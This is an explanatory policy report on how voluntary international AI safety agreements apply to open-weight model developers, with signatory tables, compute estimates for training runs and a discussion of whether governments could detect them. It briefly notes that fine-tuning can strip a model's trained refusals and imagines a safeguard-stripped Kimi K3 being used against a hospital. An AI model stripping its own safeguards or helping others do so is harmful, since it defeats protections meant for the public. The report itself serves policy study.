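# Open-source AI developers and the transparency demands of international safety agreements

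## What is an openly released frontier model, and why did safety agreements raise a problem for it?

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model over enormous quantities of text, code or images and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The finished weights define the model's behaviour, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of them, according to the newsletter aicentral in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, and the file can be several hundred gigabytes. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data. Fine-tuning can adapt a general model to one profession or language, and it can also remove the refusals that the developer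 trained into it.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some developers release these models openly, publishing the weights for anyone to download. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made international agreements on the safety of frontier models, most of them voluntary. The agreements call for developers to be open with governments about risks, tests and safeguards. It is unclear whether a voluntary agreement can govern a model once thousands of strangers have copies of it.

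### From closed models to open data

Claude, from the US company Anthropic, is a closed model. Customers send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers, but they do not get the model's weights.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot unveiled it in July 2026, demand overwhelmed the company's computers within three days and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers, as Krywko reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Moonshot then put the weights on the download site Hugging Face, along with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up*. Other organisations can now modify K3 and run it on their own machines, which spreads the model further than Moonshot's computers could.

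OLMo, from the US research institute Ai2, is open-source AI because its weights come with the training data, the training code and the evaluation method. It is also an open-data project, meaning one that publishes its training data or a full account of it. The national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers is an open-data project too. The consortium released the weights, the data and the training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

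In everyday use, people call all of these except Claude "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, is stricter. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". Data information is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can obtain whatever is public or for sale. A description is enough for data that the developer cannot share, though people in the field still dispute this concession. Weights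 qualify as "open source weights" only if the developer also releases the code and data information behind them.

The Linux Foundation's scheme, *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), sorts releases more finely. It lists 17 components of a complete release and arranges them in three classes, each of which includes the one below it.

| Class | What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do |
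|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Run, study, modify and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Class III, plus evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model | Test the developer's claims |
| I, Open Science | Class II, plus training datasets, data-processing code, a research paper and weights from intermediate stages of training | Inspect the model's whole development and try to reproduce it |

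(A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and risks. A data card describes a dataset in the same way.)

Under this scheme, a component counts only if it has an open licence. BLOOM is only "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it, even though the grassroots BigScience workshop built it. GPT-J, from the volunteer group EleutherAI, counts as open.

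The Open Source Initiative's test is pass or fail, and White and colleagues warn readers not to treat their classes as a gradient of openness, because a licence is either open or it isn't. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is therefore a little loose in citing both schemes as treating openness as a spectrum. Completeness, meaning how much the developer releases of what went into making the model, does come in degrees. For a safety agreement, completeness is probably more important than openness. A government that wants to know how a developer tested a model learns more from a Class II release than from the weights alone, whatever the licence permits.

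Frontier developers mostly stay near the bottom of the openness scale. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, likewise hold that most frontier models labelled "open source" are really open-weight. In practice, an openly released frontier model is an open-weight model whose training data remains private.

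### Three roles

Several parties handle a published model. The first developer trains it and decides to publish it, as Moonshot did with K3 and the Chinese company Alibaba did with its Qwen family. A maker of derivative models alters the published weights by fine-tuning, merging two models, or quantizing (storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware). A hosting platform stores the files and serves the downloads.

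White and colleagues distinguish only between the "producer" who originates a model and the "consumer" who uses it, and their consumers include everyone from a person typing questions to a company that retrains the weights. This distinction is too coarse for questions of disclosure, since a fine-tuner makes a model that the first developer has never tested. The parties also know different things. The first developer knows the training data and its own test results. The maker of a derivative knows what they changed but often little about the model they started from. The hosting platform can see which account uploaded a file and how often people downloaded it.

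Derivatives far outnumber original models. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". By August the platform's narrower count was 151,448 and growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. By the end of November it had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of the platform's autumn report. Alibaba gave a figure of over 300,000 in an August statement to Fortune (2026). The differences seem to come from what each party counts as a derivative. A government that wanted a report from every maker of a derivative would first have to define the term.

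Most of these models matter little individually. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. But the people who adapt models are important as a group. Hugging Face reports that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small collectives concentrate on quantizing, adapting and redistributing other people's base models. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions, is one of the largest sources of derivatives.

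### The objection of November 2023

On 1 November 2023, at a summit in the UK, 28 countries and governments, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, announced the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which called for transparency from frontier AI developers. Two days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring AI firms to report the risks of their technology, and the G7 group of rich democracies had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Such measures are naturally aimed at companies with offices and legal departments.

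Woollacott (2023), in *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, reported reactions for the trade site ITPro, including two about open source. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the software security firm AppOmni, thought the biggest challenge was that the open-source ecosystem was "really close to enterprises" in making frontier AI and would not follow the guidelines. Thacker said, "Developers in their basement aren't going to be fully transparent with their respective governments." Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, a British body for open technology, wanted "hard practicalities" in the agreement. Brock also wanted the open-source software and open-data business communities included, saying their input would help to "appropriately shape the transparency called for in the Declaration".

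Thacker has good reason to worry, because a voluntary agreement binds only those who join, and a single capable developer who stays out can publish weights that nobody can recall. Brock did not deny this, but argued that people who already work in the open know what they can practicably disclose, and that an agreement drafted without them may demand the wrong things. The two were also talking about somewhat different people, Thacker about individuals at home and Brock about organised communities and businesses. Their remarks mix four questions that have different answers.

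The claim that open models were "really close" to the best closed ones was generous in 2023. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The claim is more accurate now, as Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap still varies by task. According to autumn figures reported by 凤凰网, Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. On a test of scientific work, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

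But companies built those open models. aicentral counts six major labs in three countries that publish open-weight models competitive with the frontier. The independent developers in Hugging Face's figures mostly adapt what such labs release. Thacker's point about closeness to the frontier therefore applies to companies like Moonshot, while his point about basements applies to the makers of derivatives. Both points would apply only to an independent developer who can train a frontier model, and he named none.

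Thacker predicted, without evidence, that open developers would not be "fully transparent". This is plausible for hobbyists, who risk no penalty by ignoring a voluntary request and gain little by answering it. The habits of people who upload models give the prediction some indirect support. White and colleagues cite a count in which 64.67% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, even though a licence is about the simplest paperwork there is. Much of that neglect may be harmless, since few people download most models. Some developers will also seem unwilling to disclose information that they don't have. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen at home, for example, cannot tell a government what Alibaba trained it on. And "fully transparent" is a strict standard, which a large company could fail as easily as a hobbyist.

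Governments can test a model themselves if its weights are public, so they might not need the developer to tell them about it. The Decoder reports that a British institute tested Kimi K3 independently of its developer, Moonshot, and found its hacking abilities far behind those of frontier models. But the weights do not come with a list of the training data. A test that begins after publication also comes too late to prevent it because, as Tse and colleagues stress, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The Open Source Initiative, which advocates openness, similarly cautions in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that public availability "does not necessarily imply meaningful openness".

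Brock's remark raises the question of who should write the terms. The political economist Elinor Ostrom's work supports the call for inclusion. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations, and found that in the durable ones most people affected by the rules could take part in changing them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's principles to AI and treats projects like BigScience, which trained its model on publicly granted supercomputers, as commons of this kind. However, another of her principles is a clear boundary around who belongs, and Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, with no body that could sign for all of them. BigScience, Ai2 and the businesses Brock mentioned could send delegates to a negotiation, but it is much harder to see who would represent the developers in Thacker's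 basement.

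## What do the agreements ask developers to disclose, and which open developers have signed?

Joseph Thacker predicted in 2023 that independent developers would not be "fully transparent" with their governments. None of the voluntary agreements asks for full transparency. Most ask companies for particular documents, let the companies decide the details, and set no penalty for failing to provide them. Since 2023, the documents requested have also shifted from accounts of severe risks to statistics on how people use AI.

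### The first requests, in 2023

Only states adopted the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The states make their main request to developers in one sentence, asking "all relevant actors" to be open, in whatever way suits their context, about how they plan to track dangerous capabilities and limit the harm.

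This request is so soft that a developer could satisfy it by describing its plans, without showing anyone a test result. The states named no recipient or deadline, and they left each developer to judge what is appropriate in its context. "All relevant actors" is broad enough to include a volunteer group or a person who fine-tunes models at home, but a later passage on increasing transparency mentions only "private actors developing frontier AI capabilities". The text never mentions open release. A hobbyist who never writes to a government therefore breaks no promise, and it is hard to think of anything a company could do that would clearly be a breach.

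Even the scope is uncertain, because the states defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, most of the large models that open developers now release would probably qualify. If it means the day someone reads the declaration, a developer whose model trails the leaders by Epoch AI's figure of four months could argue that the request does not apply to it.

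Some companies went further around the same summit and agreed to let governments examine models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* puts the number at eight, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) puts it at four. According to Politico, three of those four had yet to give the UK's testing institute that access by late April 2024. Early access is probably more useful to a government than a written plan when a developer intends to publish the weights, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

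The G7's code of conduct, from the same week, is much more detailed. Any organisation may follow it, including a university or a non-profit. Its eleven actions include publicly reporting what AI systems can and cannot do, disclosing policies for managing risk, and sharing information about incidents with governments, researchers and other developers. Nobody collected the results until February 2025, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting scheme. Developers answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers on its website, which leaves out developers that don't answer. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, all of which publish the weights of some of their models, took part in the first round.

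The code does not fit open release well. It lists securing model weights as one possible safeguard but has no separate advice for developers who publish their weights.

### Safety frameworks at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, states and companies signed different documents. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on a general statement of cooperation, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixteen organisations made a much more specific pledge, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

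Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, a company sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations that would exceed them. The company assesses its models against the thresholds before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. The framework also sets out which safeguards should keep the risk below each threshold and what the company will do if a model reaches one. If safeguards can't keep the risk below the thresholds, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

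Signatories promise to tell the public how they carry out these steps, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They promise more detail to "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as academics and civil society groups take part in assessing the risks, so a company could presumably comply by stating that no outsiders take part.

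The pledge sets no specific penalty for companies that break it. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

The pledge does not discuss open release, but the companies promise to protect "unreleased" model weights, and that word appears both times the pledge mentions weights. The pledge therefore does not require developers to guard weights they have already released. The drafters presumably chose the word so that companies such as Meta and Mistral, which publish weights, could sign.

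The other promises still apply to an open developer. A signatory should take account of foreseeable misuse and of how well its safeguards work. Since someone will foreseeably fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals, an honest risk assessment would have to assess the model as if its refusals were already gone and compare that version with the threshold. The pledge does not make this explicit, so a company could test only the version it ships and still say it had followed the text.

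The pledge's arrangement for confidential information is poorly suited to models that people use across borders. It defines an organisation's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name Zhipu.ai, is based in China, so China's government has the best claim to its confidential details. People in London or Nairobi can download the same model, but Z.ai has promised their governments only what it publishes, unless it chooses to treat them as trusted actors too. A volunteer group that works online might have no headquarters, and therefore no home government under the pledge.

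The pledge also has a loophole for developers slightly behind the frontier. The companies limited their promises to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, that covers only a handful of models at any time, so an open developer a few months behind could sign in good faith and have no models covered. Most readers would probably interpret the limit a little more loosely, but no one has the authority under the pledge to decide which models it covers.

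### China's domestic pledge

Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory when the UK and South Korean governments announced the Seoul pledge. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with ties to the Chinese government. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for serious dangers by attacking them as an adversary would, and to be more open about the models' abilities and limits.

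These promises resemble parts of the Seoul pledge, which is some evidence that Chinese open developers do not reject safety disclosure altogether. The two differ in who can ask for more, because a foreign government is not a party to the Chinese commitments and has no claim under them to anything beyond what DeepSeek chooses to publish. Neither the Chinese signatories nor the Seoul companies face a legal penalty if they fall short.

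### From severe risks to usage statistics

The focus of the summits had changed by the fourth one, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Singh describes the shift in a Carnegie Endowment collection, *For People, Planet, and Progress*. Bletchley concentrated on existential risks, and Seoul added networked safety institutes and company pledges. Paris widened the agenda to public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. The main theme at New Delhi was spreading AI and using it for development.

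The United States, China and other states endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did international organisations. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted 88 endorsements just after the summit, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91, which may include late endorsements. The declaration is voluntary and does not direct any particular developer to report anything. It covers access to AI, health care, education, ethical safeguards and transparency, but Nolan found the operational details thin. It presents open-source AI as a way to spread useful applications and notes a shared collection of tools called the Trusted AI Commons.

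Companies again had a separate pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) gives the wording of its two parts. First, by the next summit, signatories will publish statistics on how people use AI in the economy, based on anonymised, aggregated usage data. They may do this themselves or contribute to an international effort. Second, they will test how well their models work in a selection of languages and cultural settings. Each company may choose the tools, the benchmarks and the AI systems it tests.

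Neither part concerns dangerous capabilities, thresholds or safeguards. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that these subjects "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, calling it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoping that they would lead to binding international agreements. The New Delhi pledge did not replace the Seoul one, so a company that signed both has made both sets of promises, while a company that signed only at New Delhi has promised nothing about severe risks.

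The promise about usage suits closed models far better than open ones. Anthropic can count requests to Claude because every request reaches its servers. When someone downloads Llama and runs it on their own machine, Meta normally receives no record of what they do with it. Meta could publish statistics from its own services, but these would leave out everyone who runs the model elsewhere. Moonshot would face the same problem with Kimi K3, and Ai2, which mainly gives its models away, would have even less to report. A hosting platform could supply download counts, but these are a poor guide to use because one download might sit unused for years while another serves a million people.

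Language testing, by contrast, doesn't require the developer's cooperation. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a test in Yoruba or Tamil and publish the score, so open communities could do much of this work themselves. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) write in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that the clause on language testing was the first of its kind and resulted from years of research and advocacy in natural language processing. That gives some support to Amanda Brock's view that people who build and study these systems can improve what an agreement asks for. But companies already have commercial reasons to care about languages, and it may be harder to win a clause that obliges them to reveal something unflattering.

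### Who is on the lists

The Seoul commitments now have twenty signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the four that joined later as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. MiniMax and 01.ai are Chinese, which brought the number of Chinese signatories to three.

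The list of New Delhi signatories is less certain. The Indian Express named nine "among others": Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Indian developers Sarvam, Gnani, BharatGen and Soket AI. In the ceremony transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the Indian minister calls twelve leaders to the stage by first name only. A few more developers probably signed, so "not named" in the table does not mean a developer refused.

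| Developer that publishes weights | Home country | Seoul safety pledge | New Delhi pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Google | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | United States | Yes, since February 2025 | Not named |
| Ai2 | United States | No | Not named |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | Not named |
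| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Yes | Not named |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Yes | Not named |
| MiniMax | China | Yes, since February 2025 | Not named |
| 01.ai | China | Yes, since February 2025 | Not named |
| DeepSeek | China | No | Not named |
| Alibaba | China | No | Not named |
| Moonshot AI | China | No | Not named |
| Sarvam | India | No | Yes |

Ten of the fifteen open developers in the table have joined the Seoul pledge, seven at the outset and three more within a year. Several of them keep their strongest models closed, so a signature from OpenAI or Google is weak evidence about developers whose whole business depends on open weights. The signatures of Mistral and Z.ai are better evidence about those developers.

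The absences are more worrying than the total suggests, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which are among the world's most important open developers, are missing from the Seoul list. Of the makers of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, only Z.ai made the Seoul promises. The biggest gap in the voluntary system is therefore among companies with investors and known addresses rather than individuals working at home.

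Ai2 has not signed the Seoul pledge, though it already discloses more about its data and code than the pledge requires. The pledge also calls for a safety framework with thresholds, which is a separate document that publishing data and code does not provide. Research bodies can sign, as the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi did. No volunteer group or individual appears on the Seoul list or among the names from New Delhi. This is not very surprising, because the promises are written for organisations with money for testing and staff to assign responsibilities to.

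### The US–China incident channel

China and the United States, home to most of the developers in the table, have also begun to talk directly about AI incidents. In an earlier attempt, officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a new dialogue began in September 2026 as part of trade talks.

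Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with another round of dialogue planned for November. The two governments' announcements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council wrote "AI". The only parties are the two states, so no developer signed, and neither announcement includes a request for developers to disclose anything.

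The governments also did not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the word would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital, and Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

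Trump set limits on the exchange from the start, saying of the American lead in AI, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Meanwhile, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI. China seems to have little reason to accept a rule that would make open release harder, and nothing in the published wording suggests that anyone proposed one.

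The November meeting in Shenzhen produced little that bears on developers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced instead that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put this in a written statement. Trump also told reporters that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

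An incident channel is less useful for open models because the developer may not know how its model is being used. If someone in a third country downloaded Kimi K3, removed its safeguards and used it to break into an American hospital's network, Moonshot might learn of the attack from the newspapers, and the Chinese government might know no more than Moonshot. Beijing could still use the channel to assure Washington that it had not ordered the attack, but the channel would not provide any information that Moonshot never had.

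### Whom a signature binds

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on when to notify each other. His point applies to every declaration by states. A head of government who signs a political declaration announces what the government intends or hopes for, but creates no offence or reporting duty for people in the country. Developers do not have to change anything until the state passes a law or uses its existing powers. Even a treaty mainly places duties on states, which usually have to turn them into domestic rules before private companies must comply.

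We can infer almost nothing about what a developer has promised from what its government has signed. China joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but that did not commit Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot to a safety framework. China was not among the countries whose leaders signed the declaration in Seoul, but Zhipu still joined the companies' pledge there.

A company's pledge covers only its own conduct, so it cannot create duties for a competitor or a customer. Meta's signature at Seoul does not commit a stranger who downloads and fine-tunes Llama. Meta could add conditions to the licence, but users may ignore them, and conditions that restricted the model's use would take it further from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

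Governments keep using such pledges despite this because companies under very different legal systems can make the same promise without waiting for their legislatures. Companies can also try several ways of keeping the promise before anyone writes a rule, and publishing it gives outsiders something definite to check. These advantages exist only if the developer is willing to sign. A government needs a law to reach a developer who won't, which is why the EU has linked its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to binding legislation.

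## Can an independent developer build a frontier model without a government knowing?

Disclosure rules, voluntary or binding, work only if governments know who is training powerful models. In 2026 nobody can build a frontier model with equipment at home, although Thacker's image of developers in a basement suggests that someone working alone could do so unnoticed. A lone developer can, however, download a model that is a few months behind the frontier and modify it without any government knowing.

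### Three groups of open developers

Funded companies publish the strongest open weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable, and all four come from Chinese companies. These models are very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Like most large models now, it consists of many "experts", only a few of which process any one token (a word or piece of a word). Its active parameters, the ones used for a given token, number 104 billion.

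Non-profit and public research teams form a second group, and they have come close to the companies. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models that a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026. In the team's comparison with four open-weight rivals, including GLM-5.2, the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, came first or second on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with software tools, but it was weaker on expert-level science. The team also published 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code and the logs of 58 training runs, which is far more than the companies usually disclose.

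Another project, Marin, began at Stanford University. Open Athena, the non-profit that now employs its engineers, describes its newest model in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing time, and anyone can watch the training live on a public web page. The team published a forecast of the model's benchmark score before the end of training, which was due on 1 December. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes a model of about a trillion parameters trained on shared public computers in the European Union, where a public body presumably had to approve the computing time.

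The third group is independent developers, who mostly modify models that companies made. Some also train small models from scratch. They differ from the other two groups mainly in having less money, which matters because large training runs need so much computation.

### What a training run costs

A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction. It then needs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The rule leaves out some of the work of handling long texts, so it gives an estimate and not an exact count.

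DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024 with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Suppose an independent developer owns a server with eight H100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Each H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips are idle some of the time while data reaches them, so a reasonable estimate is 40% of the maximum, or about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second for the whole server. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 33 years.

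DeepSeek's own figures support this estimate. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.788 million chip-hours of training on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Eight chips would need 40 years to do the same training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses different formulas and arrives at 2.9 × 10^24 operations, about 12% below the rule-of-thumb estimate.

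Newer models need more computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger model in the series, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, or 97 years on the same server. Even so, DeepSeek places V4-Pro three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. If Moonshot used as many tokens for Kimi K3, training it on the server would take about two centuries.

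A developer can, however, rent chips instead of buying them. DeepSeek priced V3's training at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour. That covers only the chip time for the run, not salaries or earlier experiments. It is far beyond a hobbyist's budget, but a rich individual or a small start-up could afford it. At the same rate and efficiency, V4-Pro's computation would cost perhaps $16 million.

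### Would anyone notice?

Governments have tended to see large training runs as hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that developers have usually trained each large model in one big data centre, and that such centres are easy to detect and belong to a handful of organisations.

This is truer of the largest runs than of the ones behind open models. DeepSeek did the main part of V3's training in less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that one of Anthropic's sites holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A cluster of DeepSeek's size would take up less than 1% of such a site, so it would be hard to spot in satellite pictures. The company renting out the chips would know its customer, but would not necessarily tell a government unless a law required it. Some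 laws set a computation threshold above which developers must report.

A developer with a few million dollars could probably train a model like V3 without a government knowing at the time. Publishing the weights would reveal that the model exists, and companies often announce a model before then to attract customers. For Kimi K3, even the results of a joint British and American test were published four days before the weights, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

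### Training over the internet

Independent developers could also pool their machines. If thousands of people each contributed a little computing power, there would be no large data centre to find.

The main obstacle is the speed of home internet connections. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step to keep their weights identical. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days, and the full run about 5,000 years. Engineers get around this by letting each participant train alone for many steps and then share a heavily compressed summary of the changes to its weights.

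Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) used this method to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, in what they call the largest run of its kind. Anyone could join, and at least 70 participants did, with up to 20 contributing at a time. Each trained for 20 minutes, compressed its updates more than 146-fold, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging them. A program checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain-based system rewarded the useful ones. On several standard tests, the model roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

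That is impressive engineering, but it is beyond what most individuals could do at home. The organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Each server also held a full copy of the model, and V4-Pro, which has 22 times as many parameters, would not fit.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, came closer to what Thacker described. They split the model into seven stages, so each participant had to hold only one, and most of the 330 contributing machines used consumer graphics chips. Training continued for 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as an ordinary data centre would have. The resulting model, Pluralis-8B, is tiny by current standards, and one server with eight H100s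 could have trained it in about three months.

| Model | Trained by | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Company | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Company | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33 years |
| Marin 535B | Non-profit | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25 years |
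| K2-Horizon 375B | University | 24 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24 years |
| Covenant-72B | Volunteers' servers | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5 years |
| Pluralis-8B | Mostly consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3 months |

Neither internet run was secret. A named company organised each one, and in the Agora run that company, Pluralis Research, controlled the service that admitted new machines. A project that needs hundreds of strangers has to advertise, and a civil servant could join any run that is open to everyone. People who trusted one another could keep a run secret, but they would probably have much less computing power.

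Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet up to December 2025 used about a thousandth of the computation behind the biggest closed models. But the computation used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen within the decade, mainly because organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

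Epoch AI thinks that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on the size of two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

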